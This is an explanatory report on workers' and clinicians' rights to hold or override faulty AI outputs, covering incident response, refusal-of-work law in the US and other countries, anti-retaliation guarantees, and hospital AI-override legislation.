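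Staff should then preserve the evidence before anyone tries to fix the system. They need to save the doubtful output, the input that produced it, and any documents or sensor readings the system used. They can't rely on the input to reproduce the output, because many AI models can give different answers to the same question. If the system is still acting, staff can cut its access to other programs and copy its records before shutting it down, since a shutdown could erase anything it had not yet written to storage.

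Freezing the model version means keeping the exact version that produced the output, with its settings and instructions, and preventing updates from replacing it. The employer doesn't have to keep using that version. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the employer will need a contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions. Otherwise, a supplier that fixes the fault quickly may leave nobody able to establish what went wrong.

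The search for other affected cases is similar to the "extent of condition" check at SLAC. The safest approach is to begin with every output since the system last worked correctly, and narrow the search once the cause is clearer. Staff should first check outputs that have already taken effect, since the people affected by them have the least time.

Work also has to continue during a stop. Perez recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI, and these need capacity and practice. Suppose an AI system processes 2,000 applications a day, and six employees can each process 40 by hand. Together they can process 240, or 12%, so the employer has to decide in advance which applications can't wait. Staff should also process some real applications by hand every month. Otherwise, the employer may have written instructions for the manual method but no one left who knows how to use it.

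### A missing allergen

A hypothetical factory makes chilled meals for schools. Its AI system reads recipes and ingredient lists, writes allergen labels and sends them to the printers. The system's supplier updated it at 2:00 a.m.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:12 a.m. | A packer sees that a chicken curry label doesn't list milk, although she watched a cook add cream. She calls a stop. |
| 9:14 | The crew moves the unpacked trays to the chiller, because food left on the belt could spoil. |
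| 9:17 | Her supervisor calls the duty controller, who tells the printing room and holds the next truck. |
| 9:20 | The controller cancels 14 waiting label jobs. A technician saves the evidence and asks the supplier to freeze the current version. |
| 9:35 | The quality manager checks the carton and finds that it contained dairy cream. The label is wrong. |
| 9:45 | Packing resumes slowly, with staff writing labels by hand from the recipes. |
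| 9:50 | Two other employees start checking the 38 labels the system has produced since the update, beginning with eight on meals that have already left. |
| 10:02 | One of the eight is wrong. The controller phones the driver, who is due at the first school at 10:40. |
| 10:47 | The employees finish checking and have found six wrong labels in total. |
| 12:00 p.m. | The supplier provides a correction, and the curry label now lists milk. The production manager wants to restart. |
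| 12:10 | The packer objects that nobody has tested the other labels. The dispute goes to the head of food safety, who doesn't report to production. |
| 12:40 | A test on all 38 labels shows that the correction fixed four of the six errors. The system stays off. |
| 1:30 | The version from before the update produces all 38 labels correctly. |
| 1:45 | The head of food safety authorizes a restart with the old version, on condition that a person checks every label for a week. |
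| 1:48 | The quality manager tells the packer what they found and what will change. She has no further objection. |
| 1:50 | The duty controller tells both shifts and releases the hold. |

The AI system was out of use for four hours and 38 minutes, but packing stopped for only 33 minutes because staff could still write labels by hand. The two employees checked the meals already on the road first. At three minutes a label, they needed 57 minutes for all 38 labels, so if they had left the shipped meals until last, they would have found the error only after the driver had reached the first school.

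The most dangerous moment was probably noon, when the label that had caused the stop was corrected. The production manager could point to that label, but two others would still have been wrong. Testing 38 labels doesn't prove that the old version is sound either, so the head of food safety required a person to check each new label.

If the carton had contained coconut cream, the packer would have been wrong and the stop could have ended at 9:35, after 23 minutes. Even then, the quality manager should have gone back to her, explained what was in the carton and thanked her for asking.

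## What the law gives a worker who stops

The packer who stopped the meal factory's labels had an employer that was willing to listen. If she had worked in the United States and been fired for delaying the restart, the main federal protection for workers who refuse dangerous work probably wouldn't have helped her, because the missing milk warning endangered schoolchildren, not her. She would have had a better claim under a food safety law that protects employees who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is a violation. American workers who stop equally dangerous work can have very different rights, depending on their industry and who was in danger.

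### Section 11(c) and its five conditions

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to fire or otherwise discriminate against employees for using their rights under the Act, including the right to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces it. The Act doesn't mention refusing work. A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, covers refusals and begins by stating that workers have no general right to walk off a job because conditions might be unsafe. The department expected employers to fix most hazards once they knew of them, and OSHA to inspect if they didn't.

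Paragraph (b)(2) of the regulation makes an exception for a worker who would otherwise have to choose between doing the task and avoiding serious injury or death. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, lists the five conditions that OSHA's investigators apply:

1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. The worker refuses in good faith.
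3. The worker has no reasonable alternative, such as another task or a safer way of doing the same one.
4. There isn't enough time to remove the danger through the regular legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.
5. Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

A refusal has to meet all five conditions. Suppose a warehouse's AI system sends a worker into an aisle where robots are still moving. He asks his supervisor to halt the robots, but she says no and has no other work for him. If he then refuses to enter the aisle, he would probably be protected. But if the system gives the same instruction every Tuesday, he has six days in between to call OSHA, and the fourth condition requires him to do so.

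OSHA investigators have misapplied that condition. In one case Garrahan describes, an employer fired a laborer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't contacted the agency, without asking whether he'd had time. In fiscal 2014, about 22% of the cases discussed by two internal review panels involved a possible misuse of the refusal rule.

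The agency has also been inconsistent about how close the danger must be. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* says workers must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists, while Garrahan's checklist for investigators notes that the risk "need not be 'imminent'". A worker who reads only the public page might continue a task she could legally have refused.

A worker whose refusal fails the test may still have a case, because section 11(c) separately protects safety complaints. Garrahan describes a staffing agency laborer who blamed poor protective equipment for the infection in his hands. His repeated warnings were protected, even though his later refusal to work probably wasn't. Workers therefore have good reason to tell a supervisor about the danger before they stop, in writing if there is time.

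### The two men at Whirlpool

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the Labor Department could create this exception. At Whirlpool's plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried appliance parts, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught any that fell. Maintenance workers stood on the screen's iron frames, and sometimes on the mesh, to clear it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. The company was installing heavier wire when, on June 28, 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh. Whirlpool then forbade workers to step on the mesh or the frames.

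Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, thought the screen was still unsafe. They raised it with the maintenance superintendent on July 7 and asked the safety director for an OSHA contact on July 9. The director told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but gave them the number, and Deemer called that day. On the next night's shift, their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's own rule. They refused, and Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and put written reprimands in their files.

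The trial court found that the danger was real and the men's fear genuine, but it held the regulation invalid. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The justices reasoned that Congress had passed the Act to prevent deaths, and that it would be strange to read it as making a worker face a serious danger when no inspector could arrive in time.

Whirlpool had argued that Congress rejected two similar powers, a "strike with pay" provision for workers exposed to toxic substances and a power for officials to shut down plants. The Court distinguished both from the regulation, which merely let workers keep themselves out of danger. Workers could have used the pay provision only 60 days after an official finding, which made it useless in an emergency, and the shutdown power would have belonged to the government.

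The Court upheld the right on this reasoning, which also shows how much narrower the right is than stop-work authority. The Court noted that employees could not order their employer to fix the hazard or "clear the dangerous workplace of others". Deemer and Cornwell also acted at their own risk, because an employer may fire or reprimand a worker if a court later finds that the worker refused unreasonably or in bad faith.

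The Supreme Court held that the reprimands were clearly discrimination but left it to the trial court to decide whether Whirlpool owed the men pay for the six hours. The regulation doesn't itself require pay for refused time. But the Court defined discrimination as treating an employee less favorably than others in a similar position, so a company that normally pays workers it sends home early might still break the law by docking the pay of only those who refuse work. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) therefore slightly overstates the rule when it reports that employers "have no obligation to pay workers" for that time.

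Regular enforcement was slow in this case. OSHA proposed a $600 penalty after the fatal fall and ordered Whirlpool to correct the hazard immediately. Nearly five years after the accident, a review commission upheld the citation and gave the company six more months to comply.

### Stopping work together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 separately protects workers who stop together over their working conditions, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven employees walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court sided with the workers and said they didn't have to prove that walking out was reasonable. That test is much easier to meet than section 11(c)'s, although employers can generally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over conditions.

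Federal labor law can sometimes protect a worker who stops work alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty, and the Supreme Court treated this as joint action because he was relying on a right in his union's contract. If a union negotiates a right to hold AI outputs, federal law as well as the contract may therefore protect a single worker who honestly and reasonably uses that right.

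Many union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so they don't violate the ban. But the Supreme Court has required objective evidence of the danger, so unease about a new scheduling program would not be enough. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 also doesn't cover independent contractors or supervisors, who can include charge nurses.

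### Stronger laws for rail, mining and nuclear work

OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* summarizes how the conditions vary by industry. The railroad statute, 49 USC 20109, protects employees who refuse to break a federal safety rule or work in a hazardous condition, and those who refuse to authorize the use of equipment, track or structures that present an imminent hazard. This last protection is the closest of these rights to stop-work authority, because an inspector who refuses to release a locomotive may prevent anyone from using it. The employee must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative, but the danger doesn't have to be to the employee.

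Railroad workers also have an easier case to prove. Suppose a manager fires a signal technician partly for refusing a job and partly for often being late. Under section 11(c), the government would have to show that he would have kept his job if he hadn't refused. Under the railroad law, he only has to show that the refusal contributed to the decision. The railroad then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. If the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 210 days, he can take the case to federal court himself.

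The mining law's main advantage is speed. The government must seek an order returning a miner to work while the case continues, unless it finds the miner's complaint frivolous. The statute doesn't spell out a right to refuse work, but in *Whirlpool* the Supreme Court quoted a Senate report showing that Congress meant to protect refusals in conditions that miners "believed to be unsafe or unhealthful". In *Cameron v. Consolidation Coal* (1985), the federal mine safety commission accepted a refusal based on danger to other miners.

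Nuclear workers may refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law, even if they aren't in danger themselves, provided they have told the employer what is illegal about it. This right helps an engineer who sees that an AI-written maintenance plan skips a required test, but it is much less useful to one who finds the plan odd and can't name the rule it breaks.

Truck drivers and seamen may refuse work on broader grounds. According to OSHA, they may do so when they reasonably fear serious injury to the public, as long as they first asked the employer to correct the problem.

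### How other countries treat refusals

Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, sets a minimum standard for countries that have ratified it. Article 13 protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health.

The European Union's Directive 89/391 requires somewhat more of member states. Under Article 8(4), workers who leave their station because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer for it. Article 8(5) also requires employers to ensure that workers who can't reach their immediate superior can take steps against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or "other persons". A worker who acts carelessly loses that protection.

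The United Kingdom has dropped the condition about reaching a superior. Section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. Section 100 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for taking such steps. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he believed was unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the restaurant's customers.

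Canada's federal labour code, which covers industries such as banking, airlines and interprovincial rail, lets employees refuse equipment or tasks that endanger them or another employee, but not those that endanger only the general public. If an employee complains of being punished for a refusal, the employer has to prove that it did not retaliate.

| Law | Belief required | Whose danger counts | Time to complain | Burden of proof | Remedy |
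|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 11(c) | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury | The worker's | 30 days | Government must show the employer would not have acted but for the refusal | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| US, joint action | Honest concern about working conditions | Employees' | 6 months | Government shows the action was a motive; employer may prove it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, back pay |
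| US, rail | Reasonable belief in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anyone's, if the hazard relates to the worker's duties | 180 days | Worker shows the refusal contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence to the contrary | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, and up to $250,000 as punishment |
| US, mining | Reasonable belief in a hazard | The miner's and, in some cases, other miners' | 60 days | Miner shows the refusal was part of the motive; operator may prove it would have acted anyway | Early return to work, back pay |
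| US, nuclear | Reasonable belief that a practice is illegal | Illegality is enough | 180 days | As for rail | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU, Article 8 | Serious and imminent danger | The worker's, and others' if no superior can be reached | National law | National law | National law |
| UK, sections 44 and 100 | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger | Anyone's | 3 months; a 2025 act provides for 6 | Employer explains its action, but employees with short service must prove why they were dismissed | Compensation, possible reinstatement |
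| Canada, federal | Reasonable cause to believe there is a danger | The worker's or, for equipment and tasks, another employee's | 90 days | Employer must disprove retaliation | Reinstatement, lost pay, canceled discipline |
| ILO Convention 155 | Reasonable belief in imminent and serious danger | The worker's | National law | National law | National law |

The 30-day limit under section 11(c) is the shortest in the table. An employee who spends a month trying to settle the matter with the personnel department may lose the claim before learning about it.

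### How complaints end

In fiscal 2023, the latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page, the agency decided 2,688 section 11(c) cases, including some under its related injury-recording rules.

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 12 | 0.4% |
| Settled | 412 | 15.3% |
| "Settled other" | 263 | 9.8% |
| Dismissed | 1,550 | 57.7% |
| Worker withdrew | 451 | 16.8% |

Safety News Alert explains "settled other" as a settlement reached after OSHA referred the case to another authority. OSHA counts the first three rows as positive outcomes for the worker, and their combined share is about 26%. From 2018 to 2023 that share stayed between 25% and 30%, but OSHA found merit in only 105 of 12,957 cases.

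A worker with an open case therefore has a fair chance of getting something but very little chance of an official finding in her favor. The figures don't show what workers received. A settlement might return a worker to her job with full back pay, or it might pay her two weeks' wages without giving her the job back.

Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* explains that if OSHA finds merit in a complaint, the case goes to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue. Federal appeals courts have held that section 11(c) gives workers no right to sue for themselves, although the National Law Review suggests that they may if OSHA declines. OSHA's statistics fit the courts' view. They include a category for cases that workers take to federal court themselves, and it has no section 11(c) cases in any of the six years.

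The dismissal of a complaint is weak evidence that the worker had no cause to complain. According to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, auditors found that about 80% of investigations in the year to October 2009 lacked at least one of eight essential elements. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) criticized one regional office's work. OSHA has since changed its procedures, so these audits may not describe its current investigations.

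The figures don't separate refusals of dangerous work from other complaints under section 11(c), so they can't show how workers who refuse fare. They also leave out workers who were punished but never complained, a group nobody counts, and complaints that OSHA screened out before opening a case. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA reports receiving 14,125 complaints under all 25 of its whistleblower laws in fiscal 2025 and opening 3,352 cases. Many of the other complaints belonged with a different agency, but some came from workers who had missed a deadline or misunderstood a condition.

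Readers also can't tell from the shares which law is stronger. Only 18% of railroad cases ended well for the worker in 2023, although railroad employees have more time to file and an easier burden of proof. Another 8% moved to federal court, and OSHA's table doesn't include their outcomes there. Employers may also settle weak cases under one law and fight strong ones under another.

Pending investigations were on average 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before. OSHA acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. It proposes to move enforcement of the other 24 laws to a new Office of Civil Rights and cut its own whistleblower staff from 114 to 76. It expects these changes to speed up section 11(c) cases. Even a much faster investigation would take far longer than most people can go without wages.

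### When the danger is to someone else

Many refusal rights don't cover a worker who holds back an AI output because it endangers a patient, a passenger or a neighbor. Acting together with coworkers may not protect the worker either. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board held that the law did not protect them because they had acted for the residents, not the staff.

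In a hypothetical case, a commuter railroad uses an AI system to examine photographs of wheels and clear cars for service. The system clears one car, but the inspector responsible for releasing it sees what looks like a crack. She tells her supervisor, asks for an ultrasonic test and refuses to sign. The supervisor gets a colleague to sign and suspends the inspector.

Her claim under section 11(c) would fail because she wasn't going to ride in the car, but she would have a good claim under the railroad law. She refused to authorize equipment she was responsible for inspecting, the danger to passengers counts, and she told her employer. If the crack turned out to be a scratch, she wouldn't automatically lose, because the test is what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time. But the law protects only her job. It doesn't cancel her colleague's signature, and the car may already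 have left.

Her position would be weaker if she saw no crack but noticed that, since an update, the system had been clearing twice as many cars as before. That is a sensible reason to hold the next car, and reporting it in good faith would be safe. Refusing to sign would be riskier, because she might struggle to show that any particular car posed an imminent danger. Some useful reasons for stopping AI-directed work do not meet the legal standard, even where the law is strong.

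Suppose an operator runs a chemical plant from a control room two miles away. An AI system schedules a tank to be vented at 3 p.m., but the wind has turned toward a school where children are outside. She holds the instruction for 40 minutes, and the company fires her for the delay. She wasn't in danger, nobody else worked near the vent, and she acted alone on behalf of people who weren't employees. Neither section 11(c)'s refusal rule nor the law on joint action is likely to help her.

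If she reasonably believed that the release would break the plant's air permit, federal environmental law might protect her, provided she filed a complaint within 30 days. If the permit allowed the release in any wind, she would probably depend on state law. Many states let employees sue over a firing that violates public policy, but their courts often look for a specific statute behind the policy. Whoever wrote the permit may not have considered the school, and the operator could lose her job for acting on a risk the permit doesn't address.

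Both women would have an arguable case in Britain, since each took steps to protect other people. Under Canada's federal code, the inspector could cite the danger to the train's crew, who are employees, but the operator would have no endangered employees to cite. The European directive alone would probably help neither woman if she could reach a superior, though a member state's own law might.

If loaders had been working downwind of the tank, the operator could also have told her supervisor about the danger to them. That would be a workplace safety complaint, which section 11(c) protects even when it doesn't protect the refusal. She shouldn't invent such a danger, but workers worried about the public often forget to mention the colleagues who would be exposed first.

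In hospitals, stopping work can hurt the patient a nurse wants to protect. According to the Ontario Ministry of Labour, the province's joint right to stop work doesn't apply in certain health care workplaces if stopping would directly endanger someone's life, health or safety. Adam Hart's objection in Henderson concerned one treatment for one patient. General refusal laws fit it poorly, so some legislators have proposed separate protection for clinicians who override AI systems.

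### What an employer can promise

An employer can close much of this gap without waiting for legislation. The model clause already forbids penalties for an honest hold, but a worker needs to know what that covers. A fuller guarantee might read:

*The employer will pay everyone affected by a hold at their normal rate, including bonuses and piece rates, until work resumes or they receive other work. It will not penalize a mistaken hold unless it can show that the person knew the stated reason was false. It will not ask an agency or contractor to remove anyone because of a hold. For 12 months after a hold, someone outside the department must review any dismissal, lower rating, loss of shifts or decision not to renew a contract before it takes effect. These promises apply whether the danger was to the worker or to anyone else.*

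Whirlpool withheld a total of twelve hours' wages, and the dispute was still unresolved more than five years later. A promise of pay would have avoided it. The congressional committee behind the "strike with pay" provision warned in 1970 that workers could be "economically coerced into self-exposure", and proposed letting employers assign other work in the meantime so that they wouldn't pay for idle time. That is still a sensible arrangement. Ontario's labor ministry considers workers entitled to pay during the first stage of a refusal, while the employer investigates. The guarantee of pay should also cover colleagues who lose work because of the hold, since their anger can discourage the next person from stopping work as effectively as a manager's can.

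Under Section 11(c), a worker who refuses a task bears the risk that a court will later find the refusal unreasonable. That is a harsh rule for someone who has two minutes to judge an AI output. The guarantee moves most of that risk to the employer because it depends only on whether the worker was honest. A clerk who misreads a bank account number and holds a good payment should still get her wages. The employer may train her or correct her technique, as long as it does the same for people who make similar errors without stopping anything.

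**Contractors.** Retaliation against agency staff often doesn't involve a dismissal they could complain about. In another of Garrahan's examples, a worker from a union hiring hall refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless someone watched for pedestrians. He said the company then stopped offering him assignments. The company claimed it had paid him for the day and he had quit. A company that uses agency staff should therefore record its reason whenever it asks for a different worker, and have someone check whether the request followed a hold. Section 11(c) protects only employees, so independent contractors need a promise against retaliation in their own contracts.

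Rating software can penalize a worker for a hold without any manager deciding to. Suppose a clerk normally checks 20 invoices an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour day. If she spends one hour resolving two holds, she checks only 140, and a program that ranks staff by daily output will show a 12.5% drop, even though she still checked 20 an hour in the other seven hours. The employer should subtract time spent on holds before the program calculates her rating. The outside reviewer can then compare her later ratings and shifts with her record before the holds and with those of colleagues who did similar work.

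Workers also need somewhere to enforce the guarantee. OSHA states that it can't enforce union contracts that give employees a right to refuse work, so the union should make sure that an arbitrator can. Where there is no union, the employer should put the guarantee in individual employment contracts. American employers often state in their handbooks that nothing in them is a contract, so a promise made there may be worth little in a dispute.

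### The worry about misuse

Whirlpool's lawyers argued that Congress had not wanted employees to have a power they could use to harass their employer. The worry has some basis, since an employee who expects a bad review could hold several outputs the day before and then blame the review on those holds. A team in a pay dispute could claim to have "specific concerns" about every invoice on the last day of the month. If the employer must prove that a worker knew the reason was false, it will sometimes fail even when the worker did know.

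The guarantee protects only the hold. If a manager recorded a clerk's repeated absences in March, the clerk can't erase them by stopping a payment in April, and the outside reviewer should let the rating stand. The guarantee also doesn't allow someone to hold the same output again after the duty controller has answered the concern, unless there is new evidence. An employer that sees 50 vague holds in one afternoon can release the sound outputs within minutes and ask the people involved what they saw.

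Some legal systems give workers broad protection but penalize deliberate abuse. Canada's federal code lets an employer discipline a worker who willfully abused the right to refuse, but only if the employer can prove the abuse and all investigations and appeals have finished. In Ontario, an employer or worker who believes that a certified safety committee member stopped work recklessly or in bad faith has 30 days to complain to the labor relations board, which can remove the member's certification. An employer could adopt the federal rule and let its outside reviewer decide whether there was abuse.

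A few dishonest holds will still get through. Where pauses cost little and the possible harm is large, it would take many such holds before an employer saved money by frightening honest workers into silence. Where every pause is expensive or dangerous, the employer should limit how far one person's hold can reach and get a second opinion quickly, while keeping the promise not to punish an honest mistake.

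## Holding or overriding AI recommendations in hospitals

Several people usually handle an AI recommendation in a hospital before it affects the patient. Suppose a system flags possible sepsis and suggests an antibiotic. Details vary between hospitals, but typically a nurse or doctor reads the alert, a doctor signs an order, a pharmacist checks the drug and dose, and a nurse gives the treatment. Any of them can usually hold the treatment, but most need someone else's agreement to change it.

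| Step | How someone can hold it | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The nurse examines the patient and questions the alert | Often a doctor, if a protocol attaches tasks to the alert |
| Order | The doctor declines to sign, or changes the dose | Usually nobody |
| Verification | The pharmacist withholds approval and calls the doctor | The doctor who wrote the order |
| Administration | The nurse doesn't give the drug and calls the doctor | The doctor, though a supervisor may meanwhile assign another nurse |

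Hospitals often shorten this route in emergencies. A standing protocol may let nurses start treatment when an alert appears, without waiting for a doctor to sign a new order. Nurses can also take bags of fluid and some urgent drugs from ward supplies before a pharmacist reviews the order. The bedside nurse may then be the only person left who can stop a mistake. Adam Hart was in roughly this position in Henderson, where a physician stepped in only by chance.

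The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) described how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative at UC Davis Medical Center, received a sepsis alert for a leukemia patient and thought it was wrong. By her account, she could override it with a doctor's approval but faced discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the alert proved to be wrong. A hospital has good reason to want a second opinion before a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, but because Beebe risked discipline only if she overrode it, the rule encouraged her to comply even when she was fairly sure it was wrong.

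World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, relaying a Mercury News report, describes a complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers filed against Kaiser Permanente in July 2026. The union alleges that an algorithm assessed people seeking mental health care and recommended a level of care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser's spokesperson didn't respond to questions about the complaint, but wrote that clinicians, not AI tools, make its care decisions. If the union is right, no clinician could have held the recommendation.

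### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Some errors are easy for a clinician to catch. *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, describes a hospital that trained AI models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the records had died less often, but only because hospitals automatically gave them more intensive care. Any doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would object to sending them home.

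Other errors look plausible, and training doesn't seem to fully protect clinicians from them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the group given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

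The trial was small, the cases were on paper and the AI model is now old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but physicians might also trust it more, so the trial can't show whether they would catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

Nurses appear to have the same difficulty. In *Empirically Derived Evaluation Requirements for Responsible Deployments of AI in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), Morey and colleagues had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judge ten historical cases for signs of an approaching emergency. AI help improved their performance when the predictions were most accurate and worsened it when they were most misleading. Because nearly all the participants were students, the results may not apply to experienced nurses like Hart.

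Giving clinicians more time may not stop them from accepting wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but the researchers found an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

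The experts had formed their own view before seeing the AI's, and some still abandoned a correct answer. Explaining the AI's predictions may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), an earlier trial with 457 hospital clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the prediction did not significantly reduce the drop.

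None of these four experiments tested a compulsory delay or a warning attached to a doubtful output, so they can't show whether either would work. But they suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely on general training or on giving clinicians an extra minute with the same screen. As with the surgical checklist, a pause seems more likely to help if it gives the clinician something specific to check, such as the patient's kidney function before a large infusion.

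### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on October 9, 2025, to protect clinicians who depart from AI recommendations. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the official record shows no later action. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

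The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* would cover hospitals, home care agencies, health plans and others that employ or engage licensed health professionals. These professionals would include doctors who only have admitting privileges at a hospital and insurance staff who decide whether a plan will pay for treatment. The Act defines an override broadly, as any decision contrary to the AI system's output.

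Under the bill, each employer would need a policy allowing professionals to override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. To show why civil rights law might matter, the California committee's analysis cites a prediction tool that doctors used to decide whether women who had had a cesarean could safely attempt a vaginal birth. A 2017 study found that the tool predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino women than for similar white women, and doctors performed more cesareans on the Black and Latino patients as a result.

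Professionals can override AI recommendations only within their scope of practice, the work their license allows. So a hospital could still require a doctor's approval before a nurse changes a drug dose, but it would have more trouble defending a rule that nurses need approval to act on their own assessment of a patient.

Employers would also have to tell staff about the AI systems in use and train them in how and when to override the outputs. Each employer would set up an AI committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would meet at least every three months, review how the policies were working and report problems, such as outputs that staff often have to override. The employer would have to consider the committee's findings, but the bill doesn't let the committee suspend a faulty system.

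The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, a heavier schedule, a bad review, a lost promotion and the loss of admitting privileges. A separate provision protects people who complain about violations, help an investigation or discuss a possible violation with a coworker.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill adopts the burden of proof from the federal law that protects airline employees who report safety problems. As under the railroad law, a nurse would have to show only that her override contributed to the punishment, and the hospital would then have to prove that it would have punished her anyway. The department could impose a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and a court could reinstate them while the case continued.

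Under the bill, Hart's hospital would have needed a policy that let him depart from the alert, and it could not have punished him for doing so properly. But the charge nurse could still have asked a colleague to start the fluids, because the bill gives nobody the power to stop another person's work.

Protection for overriding an AI recommendation is less certain once a doctor has approved it. If a doctor signs an order that an AI system drafted, a nurse who withholds the drug is contradicting the doctor as well as the system. Her employer could argue that the override rules no longer apply. A hospital that wants nurses to question AI-drafted orders should extend its own policy to those a doctor has signed, and show on screen which parts the system wrote.

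### What California enacted and what Newsom vetoed

California came closer to giving clinicians comparable protection. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United announced that both houses had passed AB 1979 and AB 2575, two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association. The union called them the strongest such protections in the country and urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign both. On September 30, 2026, he signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575.

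The final text of AB 1979, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve independent professional judgment. Licensed providers must remain able to use that judgment whenever an AI system's output informs a patient's care. AB 1979 also forbids using AI to perform a clinical function that legally requires a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

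The April version was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it included a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI output, and it required professionals to use independent judgment when they reviewed and approved a decision based on one. By July, legislators had replaced this with the duty to take reasonable steps, according to a later analysis by the board.

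The change matters most when a doctor approves recommendations without reading them. Under the April wording, the hospital would have failed in its duty because nobody had exercised judgment. Under the final law, it could reply that the doctor was free to disagree, though that reply would be weaker if the hospital gave her only ten seconds per order, which is hardly enough time to form a judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) overstates the law's requirement by summarizing it as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgment.

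The softer wording also reduced opposition. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had objected that the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could include tools already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). In May, the California Hospital Association urged legislators to vote no, arguing that these tools save lives (Farouk, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). The association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral. The state's medical association also became neutral after the changes, World Journal reports. When reporters asked whether the law would stop any current use of AI, neither the sponsor's office nor the nurses' association gave an example.

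Licensing boards enforce AB 1979 and can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practicing without a license. AB 1979 does not ban retaliation, so a nurse fired by a hospital for overriding an AI system would have to rely on other law. Because California already protects hospital staff who report unsafe care, a nurse who overrides an AI output would be wise to report her concern about it too.

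AB 2575, which Newsom vetoed, would have addressed retaliation directly. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the version that reached him, and CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) also records the veto.

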